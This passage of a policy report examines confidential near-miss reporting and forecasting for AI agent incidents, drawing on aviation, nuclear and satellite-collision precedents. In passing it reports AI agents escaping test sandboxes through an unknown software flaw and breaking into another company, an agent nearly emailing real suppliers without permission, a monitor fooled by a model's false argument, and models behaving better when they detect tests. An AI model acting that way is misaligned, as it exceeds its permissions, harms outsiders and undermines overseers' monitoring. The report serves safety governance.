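Industry averages can also expose individual companies' figures. If only two developers contribute, each can use its own figure to calculate the other's. If five contribute, each can calculate only the average of the other four, which is tolerable unless everyone already knows which of them is the outlier.

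The body could wait until several developers report the same hazard, but that may take too long. TWA 514 crashed only six weeks after the first near miss. The body could also admit testing firms, cloud providers and companies that deploy agents. This would help with warnings about agents in ordinary use, but hardly at all with warnings about failures in frontier training runs, which few organisations carry out.

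A more promising approach is for the body to keep the details to itself. It could replace names with codes, hold the key separately, and compare cases without showing them to members. If three reports involved the same testing firm, for example, the body would know and could approach the firm directly. The drawback is that a court could order the body to produce the key unless a statute prevented this, whereas NASA cannot be made to reveal a name it has destroyed.

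With so few developers, the neutral body should assume that rivals will sometimes guess who filed a report. It should therefore not promise Alder anonymity, but it can promise to forbid members from using the information against Alder and to expel any who do.

### Reports from companies and from employees

Alder as a company can supply complete logs, say which versions of the model were affected and authorise engineers to answer questions, but its report will pass through its lawyers. An engineer who saw the unsent message could report it even if Alder preferred not to, and she could explain why her team had believed that every supplier in the ledger was fictional. Reynard valued first-hand accounts because they can explain why someone made an error. But the engineer may know only part of the story, and she may breach a confidentiality agreement if she attaches a log.

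She is also easier to identify than her employer. If four people worked on the test, Alder's managers start with a one-in-four chance of guessing who wrote the report, and they might recognize her by a phrase she often uses.

The FAA's waiver helps pilots who report their own mistakes keep their licences. It would do little for an AI engineer, who has no licence and mainly needs protection from her employer. NASA's rail scheme is a closer model in this respect because the rail regulator signs agreements with the carriers that employ the workers. NASA lists protection against employment action among the terms that support its two reporting systems.

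Aviation combines the two routes. NASA estimates that about 85% of ASRS reports come through airlines, which forward what employees have filed internally. A developer could do the same if reports were sent out before management could edit them. Employees who distrust the internal system would still need a way to report directly. Employee reports would also make Birch's guesses less reliable, since a report that seems to be about Alder might have come from one of Birch's own employees.

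Reports from several sources can improve the record of a single event. Wei and Heim count at least eight voluntary FAA programmes for different groups of aviation workers. They also cite a study of collisions between wildlife and aircraft, in which air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the FAA's database and added information to another 7% where someone else had reported the same collision. For AI agents, staff at the testing firm might provide these additional reports.

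### Designing a safe harbour

Under the narrowest safe harbour, modelled on use immunity, regulators could not use Alder's report against it but could still investigate the event through other evidence. A broader version would waive fines for events that meet conditions like the FAA's. The broadest would also block private lawsuits, which would require legislation and deprive victims of a way to seek compensation.

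The conditions for a waiver give fairly sensible results for the cases of 2026. Alder's near miss would qualify if Alder reported it within 10 days. OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face probably would not, since a break-in that harms another company is closer to an accident than to a near miss. The words "should have known" are also useful, because a developer that left a breach unnoticed in its logs for six months could not automatically claim that its 10 days began when somebody looked.

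The five-year condition needs rewriting for AI developers. It makes sense for one pilot, but a developer may run more than 100,000 agent tests in a few months. One violation would leave thousands of employees without their company's protection for five years, and the company would lose its incentive to report. Legislators could instead deny the waiver to a company that repeats a failure after receiving a warning about it.

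Critics can fairly object that a safe harbour shields negligence. The term "inadvertent" covers a good deal of carelessness, which the FAA accepts in order to hear about it. The risk is greater with companies, because a developer with good lawyers could report an embarrassing event early to put the facts out of reach. The federal aviation regulation protects even information "derived" from a report. An AI law should therefore state that logs, emails and test settings that existed before the report remain available to investigators and victims. It should also exclude harm to outsiders and decisions to continue after an alarm from the safe harbour. These limits would leave a careless developer largely responsible after it reports, but they would also reduce what it gains by reporting.

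Alder currently has no duty to report, so there is little to waive. A safe harbour would be worth more to developers if legislators first extended the reporting duties to near misses, as GovAI proposes.

### How SAFE compares with the aviation systems

| | ASRS | ASIAS | SAFE (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who contributes | Individuals, mostly through their airline's system | Airlines and other operators | Companies and other organisations |
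| Who holds the information | NASA | MITRE, for airline data | SAFE, under governance still to be settled |
| Government's role | Funds it; the regulator may not seek reports | Funds it and shares the board with industry | Observer without control |
| Penalty relief | Fines and suspensions waived on four conditions | Rules forbid punitive use | None |
| Output | Alerts, newsletter, public database | Studies and benchmarks for participants | Recommendations, tests and some public reports |

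The Linux Foundation cites ASRS as a precedent for SAFE and describes it as a system for analysing flight accidents, but NASA, which runs ASRS, sends accident reports to a different agency. That separation avoids a conflict that SAFE would face. SAFE would receive reports of break-ins with real victims through the same confidential channel as near misses, so it would owe secrecy to the developer and prompt notice to the organisation that the developer's agent had attacked.

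SAFE's independence is also less certain than NASA's. According to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026), the alliance itself would analyse the reports, so it would need a separate staff to fulfil the promise of independent governance. Cisco and CrowdStrike, which helped lead the drafting, sell security products and could profit from early knowledge of other companies' weaknesses.

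Gabriel Accascina, a former UN development official and a pilot, once reported himself to NASA's ASRS. He trusted NASA because it was public, had no power to punish and had nothing to sell. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, he criticizes SAFE's draft for having no such custodian. He also wants international institutions involved from the start. He would keep reports confidential but publish the lessons by default, so that a company could not block publication merely to avoid embarrassment.

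He is right about the commercial interest. The case for a public custodian is weaker, because MITRE is a private non-profit and competing airlines still trust it with their data. ASRS does not support his call for an international body either, because it is run by NASA, a national agency. SAFE could meet most of his criticism by hiring a non-profit custodian that has no AI or security products and by giving SAFE members no access to the raw reports.

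A new custodian would not change SAFE's legal position. The draft leaves existing legal, contractual and regulatory obligations in place. SAFE's membership agreement could require confidentiality and ban competitive use, but a contract cannot waive a government fine or stop a victim from suing. The FAA could make its promise to pilots because it was the agency that would otherwise have punished them.

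Justin Philip Flores raised another difficulty in a comment on Accascina's article. Air traffic controllers can see an aircraft stray whether or not the pilot reports it, so a pilot gains something by reporting first. Nobody outside Alder can see its mail queue, so even a generous safe harbour gives it little reason to report. Flores asked what SAFE could offer such a company, and Accascina replied that it would at least provide a common system of record.

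## Can a neutral body predict risky deployments, and what should it publish?

A neutral body could pass on warnings about known faults. With access to developers' records, it could probably also forecast how often a new model will show common kinds of misbehaviour, usually to within a factor of a few. There is no good evidence yet that anyone can forecast whether a particular deployment will cause a serious control incident, so the body should be cautious about publishing such forecasts about named companies.

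### Known faults and forecasts

If the body tells Birch that its testing firm has left an internet connection open in a supposedly closed test, Birch can find out in an afternoon whether the warning is right. But if the body says that Birch's new email agent has a 5% chance of contacting a stranger without permission in its first month, Birch has no such fact to check. A month without an incident wouldn't show that the forecast was wrong, because an event with a 5% chance fails to happen 19 times out of 20.

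One credible report is enough to show that a fault exists, but a forecast also requires knowing how many similar deployments went well, and companies rarely report those. A body that learns of a fault should therefore send out a warning without waiting to estimate how likely an incident is. Irregular's other clients, for example, could have checked their connections without knowing how likely an escape was.

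### What a forecast needs

A forecast for Birch's agent would draw on six inputs:

- near misses and incidents in similar deployments, including those that only luck stopped
- the number of runs in which such events could have happened
- the model's capability, since a better model may find routes that an older one missed
- the agent's permissions, such as a live mailbox, a payment card or administrator access
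- the safeguards around the agent, and how often each one has worked
- evaluation results, meaning how the model behaved in tests before release

Public sources supply little of this. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, found no widely adopted system for collecting AI near misses. They also cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. This suggests that a developer's own alarms would give an incomplete count of control incidents, although cloud service faults are a different kind of event. Most of the other inputs are in developers' logs. According to MeriTalk, participants in NIST's workshop saw a conflict here, because investigators want prompts and tool-use records that may contain sensitive information.

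The number of runs is easy to overlook. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined self-driving cars, for which California requires companies to report collisions within ten days and mileage every year. It compared this official record with the press-based AI Incident Database and found that the two were only weakly correlated from month to month (0.123, where 1 would be a perfect match). Sorting the months into phases such as "rapid expansion" gave the same result from both sources in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Between late 2020 and late 2024, the number of incidents in the press was flat, while the number per million miles seemed to fall, although that decline could easily have been due to chance.

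Abraham and colleagues propose that experts read the incident reports and judge which phase a hazard has reached. When they tried this themselves, they could tell from press accounts when the operators Waymo and Cruise started driving in California and when Cruise stopped. They had already analysed the official figures, so the test was not blind. Noticing that more cars are on the road is also much easier than predicting a crash.

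Projected incident counts do not show whether a particular deployment is risky. *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (2025) extrapolated the OECD monitor's figures from about 20 events a month in 2018 to a worst case of more than 2,500 a month by 2030. That might help a regulator plan its staffing, but Birch could not use it to decide whether to release an agent. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) counted 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database and 9,218 in the OECD's monitor, and treats such totals as a reasonable lower bound for most harms because so much goes unreported. Totals also depend on what is counted as one incident. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) gives a whole campaign one record, however many organisations it affected.

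A better design follows a group of agents from the start, whether or not they fail. *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?* (2026) borrows this design from epidemiology. It estimates how strongly particular behaviours are associated with bad outcomes, adjusting for the underlying model and the task. Because the records include uneventful tasks, the analysts can calculate rates. They accept that an unmeasured factor could explain the associations. A neutral body could copy the method only if developers gave it complete logs, which is a much bigger request than a near-miss report.

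### How the nuclear regulator scores a close call

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) quantifies near misses through its Accident Sequence Precursor programme. A review committee urged the NRC in 1978 to learn more from operating records, and the programme began in 1979, soon after a reactor at Three Mile Island suffered core damage. A precursor is an event that could have led to core damage if more had gone wrong.

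The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* page describes two measures:

- If something has upset the plant, such as a loss of outside power, the score is the probability that core damage would follow, given the upset and the equipment faults at the time.
- If equipment was out of order but nothing upset the plant, the score is the probability of core damage over that period with the fault, minus the probability over the same period without it.

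In the first calculation, analysts count equipment that failed as failed, but allow for the chance that equipment that worked could have failed too. An event scoring at least one in a million (10⁻⁶) is a precursor. The threshold is one in 10,000 for an "important" precursor and one in 1,000 for a "significant" one. At some plants, the lowest threshold is higher for upsets, which excludes routine shutdowns.

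Nuclear plants must by law report certain events. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains that a national laboratory screens the reports and drops about 85% of them. Analysts examine the rest, and when a simple calculation is not enough, they adapt a computer model of that plant to match what happened. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025), 165 reports in 2024 produced 24 candidates and nine precursors, and a tenth precursor came from an inspection.

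A storm at the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa on 10 August 2020 shows how the scoring works. The NRC's *Loss of Offsite Power caused by High Winds during Derecho* (2021) reports that winds of more than 100 miles per hour damaged all six of the plant's outside power sources. The reactor shut down automatically and two diesel generators took over. Debris then clogged a strainer in the water system serving one of the generators, and operators bypassed the strainer. Outside power returned after about 25 hours, and the core was not damaged.

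The NRC nevertheless put the probability of core damage at 8 × 10⁻⁴, or one in 1,250, just below the threshold for a significant precursor. In the most likely sequence, which accounted for about 35% of this figure, both generators fail, two systems for pumping water into the reactor also fail, and the operators cannot restore power within 30 minutes. Without the plant's portable backup equipment, the total probability would have been about ten times higher. The analyst had no suitable reliability data for that equipment, so even this mature method depended on his judgement. He tripled the failure rates for permanent equipment and listed this as a key uncertainty.

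The score treats the storm as certain because it happened, so it measures how serious the event was and does not forecast the next one. To judge whether a similar storm might pose an unacceptable risk to other plants, NRC analysts then had to put the normal frequency of such power losses back into the calculation. They looked at plants with similar weaknesses, such as single-reactor sites without an extra source of backup power. A neutral body would likewise have to score Alder's near miss and then look for other developers whose agents have the same weakness.

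The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) describes the programme's primary aim as measuring risk across all operating plants together. Predicting which plant would fail next was never its main purpose. According to the NRC, two of the 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024 accounted for about 65% of the total risk, so a simple count of precursors can be misleading.

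### What an AI version would lack

Part of the method would transfer easily. Only a mail server failure stopped Alder's message. If the server works 99% of the time, an identical attempt would succeed just as often. Alder's near miss therefore deserves almost as much attention as a delivered message, whereas an attempt stopped by a well-tested filter would deserve less.

It is much harder to estimate the chance that such an attempt leads to serious harm. The NRC can do this because it has a detailed model of each plant and long experience of how often pumps and generators fail. AI has no comparable, tested model of how accidents unfold. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) treats an incident as a chain of causes that starts with training and design choices. This helps an investigator decide what to ask, but it doesn't show how likely each step in the chain is. *Quantifying Automation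 Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) separates the chance that a system fails from the chance that a failure causes harm. It argues that estimating the chance of failure takes either tests with known error rates or logs of failures that someone caught in time.

Agents are also harder to model than pumps because they can look for another way to reach a goal when one way fails. OpenAI's agents got out through a software flaw that nobody had known about, so a diagram of possible accidents drawn up beforehand would not have included it.

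Safeguards may also fail together. Suppose an agent's caution and a separate monitor each fail once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000 attempts. But the monitor that Anthropic tried on one of its breaches accepted the model's false argument. If the same bad argument always defeats both safeguards, they fail together once in 100 attempts, which is 100 times as often as the estimate that assumes independence.

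The NRC also has only one outcome to consider, core damage, and the plants it regulates change slowly. A neutral body would have to consider theft, fraud, damaged systems and much else. The Duane Arnold analysis took nearly seven months, and an AI developer might have replaced the model by then.

For now, the body would do better to grade near misses in words, because a figure such as 8 × 10⁻⁴ would rest on invented probabilities. It could record which safeguards failed, which held, and whether those that held did so by design or by luck.

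### Pooling near misses from five developers

Birch runs its email agent 200 times and sees no near misses. At 95% confidence, it can exclude only rates above about 1.5% per run. If the true rate were 1.5%, Birch would still have about a 5% chance of 200 clean runs (0.985^200 ≈ 0.05). Dividing three by the number of clean runs gives a quick estimate of this limit.

Suppose five developers each contribute 200 runs, and the body finds four near misses among the 1,000. The estimated rate is now 0.4%, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.1% to 1.0%. Birch has learned that the hazard is real and probably affects fewer than one run in 100, if its agent resembles the others.

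That condition may well fail. Suppose all four near misses came from Alder, because only Alder had given its agent a live mailbox. Alder's rate is then 2%, five times the pooled estimate, while the other four developers had no near misses in 800 runs. If all five had the same risk, the four near misses would fall on a single developer about once in 125 times. Alder needs to act but would be reassured by the pooled estimate, and the others would worry for little reason.

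| Data | Estimate | 95% limits |
|---|---|---|
| Birch alone: 0 in 200 | 0% | Up to 1.5% |
| All five developers: 4 in 1,000 | 0.4% | 0.1% to 1.0% |
| Alder alone, if all four were Alder's: 4 in 200 | 2% | 0.5% to 5% |
| The other four developers together: 0 in 800 | 0% | Up to 0.37% |
| All five, if there were really eight near misses: 8 in 1,000 | 0.8% | 0.3% to 1.6% |

The last row shows the effect of missing reports. If developers report only half of their near misses, the true count is about eight and the estimate doubles. The published interval of 0.1% to 1.0% does not reflect this, because it allows only for chance. If developers still left out half of the near misses, collecting ten times as many runs would only narrow the interval around the wrong number. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* suggests using limits that widen with the share of incidents that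 may be unreported. The body would have to guess that share, but it could publish its guess.

The runs may not be independent either. Anthropic's first three incidents in 2026 involved six runs, so one badly configured test could produce several breaches. The body would therefore learn less from a thousand runs of one test than from a thousand runs spread across many tests.

### Forecasts checked against real use

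The best recent evidence on forecasting comes from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an earlier model and had a new model write the next reply. An automated grader counted the bad replies, such as banned sexual content or lies about using a tool. After the new model was released, the team ran the same grader on its real conversations. The study covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour and about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

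When the frequency of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. Some of these cases could be compared with OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that had caused trouble before. In those cases, the method was right 92% of the time and the usual tests 54%, little better than chance. Across recent releases, the method's frequency estimates were off by a factor of about 1.75 on average.

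Its largest error for GPT-5.4 was far bigger. The team predicted that the model would use a web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but found this in 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute the error mostly to differences between the simulation and the real product. Overall, the simulation was about as accurate as assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one, although it did better where behaviour had changed a lot. All of the lead researchers work for OpenAI. They fixed their GPT-5.4 predictions before looking at the results, but the method included an update made after the model's release.

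One reason ordinary evaluations predict real behaviour poorly may be that models behave better when they think they are being tested. In the same study, a model used as a detector classified at least 98.9% of the transcripts in every group of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. The body should therefore give a good test score less weight than a record of real use.

These results may not apply to control incidents, because the main study covered ordinary chats and excluded coding agents and business customers. In a separate experiment on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff, the researchers used a model to simulate the responses of outside tools, so that the agent could not damage live systems. Another model could hardly distinguish the simulated responses from real ones. This is promising, but a realistic simulation can still miss rare events.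 Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million.

A neutral body would also lack OpenAI's private conversations. Using a public collection of older chats, the researchers correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, and their estimates were off by a factor of 2.44. The body could make forecasts this accurate on its own, but it would get better ones by asking developers to run the simulation and submit their predictions before release.

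### Calibration and false alarms

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as she says they will. If the body is calibrated, about one in 20 of the deployments it gives a 5% risk should go wrong. Checking this takes many forecasts. If 20 deployments each have a 5% risk, there is a 36% chance that none of them fails. If the true risk is 10%, the chance is still 12%. A clean record after 20 releases would therefore be only weak evidence that the body had estimated the risk correctly, rather than at half its true level.

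The body could learn faster by forecasting common events, such as blocked attempts to send mail. It should also compare its forecasts with those of a simple rule, as OpenAI's researchers did. A forecaster who assigns every deployment the average risk may be perfectly calibrated but can't tell Birch whether its agent is more dangerous than others.

False alarms are a particular problem when serious incidents are rare. Suppose four of 200 deployments would cause a serious incident. The body correctly flags three of the four and wrongly flags 10% of the rest, about 20 deployments, so only about one in eight of its 23 alarms is correct. Satellite operators face a similar problem with uncertain collision forecasts. Whether one in eight is good enough depends on how much harm a delay would do and how bad the incident would be. But Birch should know the figure, because a company that expects every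 alarm to be right will probably start ignoring them after the second or third false one.

Acting on a warning can remove the evidence that it was right. If Birch disconnects its agent from live mail and nothing happens, the outcome doesn't show whether the warning was necessary. Simple scoring would count it as a false alarm, so the body's record would look worst among the developers that trusted it most. OpenAI's method has a related limitation. The company can check forecasts against real conversations only for models it releases, so it can't check a forecast that was bad enough to stop a release.

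The body can recover some of the evidence. It should word each forecast conditionally ("if the agent has a live mailbox") and record what the developer changed. Birch could block outgoing mail but log every attempt to send it, which would show the agent's behaviour without harming anyone. Birch could also rerun the original version in a sealed copy of the system, much as Anthropic reran its models from points in old transcripts. Comparing Birch with developers that ignored the warning would be less reliable, since they may have ignored it because their agents were safer.

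### What to publish

The body has four main choices once it has something to say.

| Choice | Who can act | Help to attackers | Harm to the company if the body is wrong | What outsiders learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private alert | Developers and suppliers that receive it | Little, unless it leaks | Small | Nothing |
| Delayed public notice | Recipients first, then everyone | Less once repairs are done | Moderate | The hazard, but late |
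| Anonymous pattern | Anyone with a similar system | Depends on the detail | Small, though rivals may guess the source | The hazard, without its source |
| Named deployment | Customers, possible victims and regulators as well | May point to a weak target | Large | The hazard and its source |

For a known fault, the body should probably send a private alert and then publish a notice on a fixed date. The alert should go to developers, suppliers and any outsiders already affected. The body should set the date at the start, because a developer with an embarrassing fault can always find a reason to ask for more time.

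In the nuclear programme, the NRC similarly gives a plant 30 days to comment on a precursor analysis and later publishes it with the plant's name. This openness is easier because the programme excludes security-related reports. An AI body could not separate safety from security as easily, because a human attacker could have used the same software flaw as OpenAI's agents. It could still publish what the agents did and withhold how they did it until the software's maker had fixed the flaw. A notice that agents with working mailboxes sometimes write to real businesses would help Birch without giving a criminal much to use.

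The body should be more restrained with forecasts. In the example with 23 alarms, naming every flagged deployment would embarrass about seven developers over false alarms for each correct one. It would also penalize openness, because a developer that reported all its near misses would give the body plenty of grounds for a pessimistic forecast, while one that reported nothing would look safe. After one such announcement, Alder's lawyers would have a strong argument for never reporting again. The body should give Birch the forecast privately, with its inputs and uncertainty, and publish only the general pattern.

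Outsiders often need to know what kind of incident is occurring more than which developer is involved. If a neutral body had learned in late May 2026 that agents in tests were reaching the internet, it could have warned hosting companies to watch for automated intruders without mentioning OpenAI. Once agents had broken into Hugging Face, however, the company needed to know whose they were so that it could get them stopped, and the body could have told it privately.

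Public naming is justified when people face a continuing danger that they can reduce only by knowing which product is involved. If Birch's released agent has a confirmed fault and Birch won't tell its customers, someone else needs to tell them to disconnect their mail. The body should first give Birch a chance to correct any factual errors, but only for days or hours if the harm is already happening.

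Forecasts can be made public later, when publishing them no longer threatens a release. Williams and colleagues suggest that developers publish their predictions and the results in system cards, the safety documents for new models. The neutral body could also publish its own forecasts and their results, including the inaccurate forecasts, and mark those where a developer changed its plans.

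## How do competing satellite operators respond to collision warnings?

Satellite operators regularly act on collision warnings from an outside body, even though almost every warning turns out to be unnecessary. SpaceX alone moved its Starlink internet satellites more than 355,000 times in the year to May 2026. Operators are less reliable about telling each other where their satellites are going. An AI scheme would struggle to get the same response, because a satellite operator can usually avoid a collision with little effort and could lose its own satellite if it did nothing.

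### From a radar track to a manoeuvre

The US military supplies the basic warnings through a process described in NASA's collision avoidance handbook (NASA, 2026). A global network of radars and telescopes tracks objects in orbit, down to about 10 centimetres across at low altitudes. Most of these sensors are also used for other purposes, and military needs take priority, so an operator may not get a fresh measurement of a piece of debris when it wants one.

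Up to three times a day, a Space Force squadron compares the predicted paths of all these objects. Its software moves an imaginary ellipsoid along each working satellite's path and flags any object predicted to enter it. The squadron then posts a message for the satellite's operator on a website, giving the time of closest approach, the predicted positions of both objects and the uncertainty in each position.

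The operator, not the military, decides whether an approach is dangerous enough to act on. The operator or a firm it hires first calculates the probability of a collision. NASA recommends acting when that probability exceeds 1 in 10,000, a common threshold across the industry. SpaceX (2026) told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites, that Starlink satellites move when the probability reaches 3 in 10 million, a threshold more than 300 times lower than NASA's.

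The operator can improve the estimate with its own data. It knows its satellite's shape and condition better than the military does, and only it knows when it plans to fire the thrusters. NASA asks operators in low orbits to submit, at least once a day, a week of predicted positions that includes every planned manoeuvre and a realistic margin of error. The squadron checks these files against the catalogue and each other.

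Next, the operator chooses when to move. A late manoeuvre has to be larger than an early one, but most risks fade as new measurements come in, so an operator that waits may not have to move at all. If it does move, NASA advises first checking that the new path doesn't lead towards another object, and using a manoeuvre that cuts the collision probability to about 3 in a million.

If the other object is a working satellite, the two operators also need to talk. Both may have seen the warning, and if both move their satellites, the two could collide. NASA tells operators to agree on which satellite will move and to keep the other on its published path until the danger has passed. The military screens new plans only every eight hours, so a plan that just misses one round can take up to 16 hours to clear.

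### How uncertainty changes the estimate

Suppose analysts expect two satellites to pass 500 metres apart, and the satellites would collide if their centres came within 10 metres of each other. If the position errors are the same in every direction, the probability of a collision is roughly

P ≈ (R² / 2σ²) × exp(−d² / 2σ²)

where R is the 10 metres, d is the 500 metres and σ is the standard deviation of the combined position error. The table changes only σ.

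| Position error (σ) | Probability of collision | Above NASA's threshold? | Above SpaceX's threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 1 in 54 million | No | No |
| 200 m | 1 in 18,000 | No | Yes |
| 350 m | 1 in 6,800 | Yes | Yes |
| 1 km | 1 in 23,000 | No | Yes |
| 5 km | 1 in 500,000 | No | Yes |

In the first row, the analysts know the positions well enough to be confident of a miss. The probability in the last row is low only because they hardly know where the satellites will be, and two small objects could be anywhere in a large area. *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events* (Hejduk, Snow and Newman, 2019) treats this as a known deficiency of the measure. An operator that relied on the probability alone could mistake uncertainty about the satellites' positions for a low risk of collision. NASA therefore tells operators to check first whether the tracking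 data are good enough to act on, since a manoeuvre based on bad data can make a collision more likely.

The example also shows how a careless or dishonest operator could prevent a warning by understating its margin of error. If the true error is 350 metres but the operator claims 100, the estimated chance of a collision falls from 1 in 6,800 to 1 in 54 million, and a rival that trusted the file would not move its satellite. SpaceX complains that some operators submit margins of error that are far too optimistic, though it does not accuse them of doing so on purpose.

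### Who sends the warnings

The US government has been trying to move this work to a civilian agency. Following a 2018 directive from President Trump, the Department of Commerce is building the Traffic Coordination System for Space (TraCSS). In a test version, operators could submit their planned positions at any time and get results within two to five minutes, according to Via Satellite's *Office of Space Commerce Releases Update to TraCSS Beta With On-Demand Screening* (2025). This would suit satellites that plan their own manoeuvres far better than an eight-hour cycle.

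TraCSS had 52 pilot users in June 2026, as well as accounts for the British and Australian governments, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *“Pilot User” Map*. Together they had more than 11,000 satellites. *TraCSS Traffic Coordination System Remains in Pilot Mode Due to Budget 'Uncertainty'* (Jewett, 2026) reports that more than 70 owners and operators had joined by late August, but that the system was still a pilot because its budget was uncertain. The administration had asked for $11 million for the whole office in 2027, down from $52.5 million in 2026. FedScoop's *Space commerce official says TraCSS work continues despite budget uncertainty* adds that the office was considering charging fees. Space companies evidently value the warnings, since they protested against an earlier proposed cut.

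Operators also run their own scheme, the Space Data Association. Intelsat, Inmarsat and SES founded it in 2009, and its members now include the world's major satellite communications companies. NASA mentions it as one way for operators to exchange planned manoeuvres when they don't contact each other directly. It is the satellite industry's closest equivalent to the Frontier Model Forum, since competitors share information through a body they run themselves. Sharing is easier for satellite operators, however, because disclosing a satellite's planned position rarely embarrasses them.

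SpaceX also warns its competitors about possible collisions. In August 2026 it expanded Stargaze, a free safety service for other commercial operators (SatNews, *SpaceX Expands ‘Stargaze’ Free Space Safety Service for Commercial Satellite Operators*, 2026). These warnings may be excellent, but SpaceX is hardly neutral, because its own satellites are often the other party. NASA advises operators to keep using the military's screening even if they use other services.

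### A collision without a warning, and a warning that went unread

On 10 February 2009, Iridium 33, a working communications satellite, hit Cosmos 2251, a dead Russian one, above Siberia. The collision left about 2,000 pieces of debris large enough to track. Iridium could have moved its satellite, but the US military was not then checking every commercial satellite for close approaches, and nobody warned the company. A public website that used less precise data had predicted a miss of nearly 600 metres. The military has since extended its screening to all working satellites. Because Iridium received no warning, the collision provides little evidence of how operators respond to one.

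In late August 2019 the European Space Agency and SpaceX exchanged emails about a coming close approach between Aeolus, the agency's wind-measuring satellite, and a Starlink satellite. The estimated probability of a collision was then about 1 in 50,000, and neither saw a need to move. It later rose to at least 1 in 1,000, well above the agency's threshold for moving a satellite. SpaceX said afterwards that a fault in its paging system had kept its on-call operator from seeing the later messages. The agency moved Aeolus on 2 September, and the satellites passed safely.

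The forecast and the plan to talk both worked in this case, but the process failed between the message arriving and a responsible person reading it. Birch could have the same problem with a warning about its email agent. Aeolus was safe because the other operator could act alone, but a business about to receive a false demand from Birch's agent usually can't do anything comparable.

### What the Starlink record shows

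SpaceX reports its manoeuvres to the FCC every six months. The counts below come from its latest filing, Advanced Television's *Starlink explains real risks of orbital collision* (2025) and Pultarova's *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly* (2026).

| Six months to the end of | Avoidance manoeuvres |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | 50,666 |
| May 2025 | 144,404 |
| November 2025 | 148,696 |
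| May 2026 | 207,152 |

Starlink grew from about 6,000 satellites in 2024 to more than 10,000 by June 2026, which created many more pairs that could collide. SpaceX also describes its current threshold as "even more conservative", so part of the increase in these figures may come from moving satellites at lower risks than before. The figures therefore don't mean that orbit became four times as dangerous in 18 months.

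SpaceX's threshold is better evidence of its willingness to act than its number of manoeuvres. If the risk estimates are right, satellites facing a risk of exactly 3 in 10 million would collide only about once in every 3.3 million encounters if they didn't move. Even at NASA's higher threshold, 9,999 of 10,000 manoeuvres would be unnecessary. Companies will evidently tolerate a very large number of false alarms if responding to each one costs them little. The hypothetical AI forecaster's alarms would be correct far more often, at one in eight.

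SpaceX also reported 22 cases in the latest six months in which a satellite did not reduce the risk as intended, roughly one for every 9,400 manoeuvres. It blamed inconsistent radar tracking for 12 and outages of the military's website for three. Another five involved newly launched satellites that had not yet gone through proper screening, and two resulted from another operator's missing or inaccurate position data. SpaceX did not say in any of the 22 cases that it had received a good warning in time and chosen to ignore it.

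This is a strong record, though SpaceX compiled it. The FCC had asked how many close approaches SpaceX identified and how many led to action, but the company did not give the total identified. Other trackers can at least see whether a satellite changed course. Few other operators have to publish such figures, so nobody can say whether SpaceX is typical.

SpaceX's rivals seem to move their satellites much less often. Outside special agreements, other operators' satellites moved to avoid Starlink satellites fewer than 20 times in the six months. Some of this may be free-riding, but SpaceX usually moves when the risk is still tiny, so the probability of a collision rarely gets high enough that an operator with a threshold of 1 in 10,000 needs to act.

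When another operator's satellite is passing through Starlink's orbits, SpaceX often agrees that the other operator will manoeuvre well before the predicted close approach. If that manoeuvre fails, SpaceX still has time to move its own satellite, so neither company has to rely entirely on the other's promise.

Even near-perfect compliance leaves some risk. Hugh Lewis, a professor of astronautics at the University of Birmingham, told Pultarova that each manoeuvre leaves a collision probability of about one in a million. He expects Starlink to reach a million manoeuvres as early as June 2027, which would give a 63% chance of at least one collision (1 − 0.999999^1,000,000 ≈ 0.63). His one-in-a-million figure is probably too high as an average, because SpaceX moves its satellites when the collision risk is only 3 in 10 million. He is right that tiny risks add up, and an AI developer that runs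 millions of agent tasks has the same problem.

### Why operators share their plans, and where they hold back

An operator that shares its plans protects its own satellite. Radar can show where a satellite has been but not where its owner plans to move it, so a rival that hasn't been told may plan a manoeuvre into the same space. NASA wants operators to publish their satellites' predicted positions for anyone to download, and calls the claim that this data contains valuable commercial secrets "simply not compelling".

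Many operators still share little data. According to SpaceX, some upload nothing for long periods, or upload only when they are about to move. Others give too little notice for anyone to check the planned move, or leave out contact details. Some files contain impossible paths, such as one that would bring a satellite in a stable orbit back to Earth. SpaceX has particular trouble with Chinese and Russian operators, who often share neither positions nor contacts.

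SpaceX has its own reasons for complaining, because the FCC wrote its voluntary commitments to report on its constellation into its licences, and it wants the commission to require the same of its competitors. By October 2026 it was calling unshared position data the main collision hazard in low orbit, according to SatNews' *SpaceX Identifies Unshared Ephemeris Data as Primary Orbital Collision Hazard in Low Earth Orbit* (2026). SpaceX's own list of 22 failures only modestly supports this claim. Poor or missing data from other operators explains two, or seven counting the newly launched satellites, while weak radar tracking explains 12. But the list may omit dangerous passes that SpaceX never knew about because the other satellite had moved without notice.

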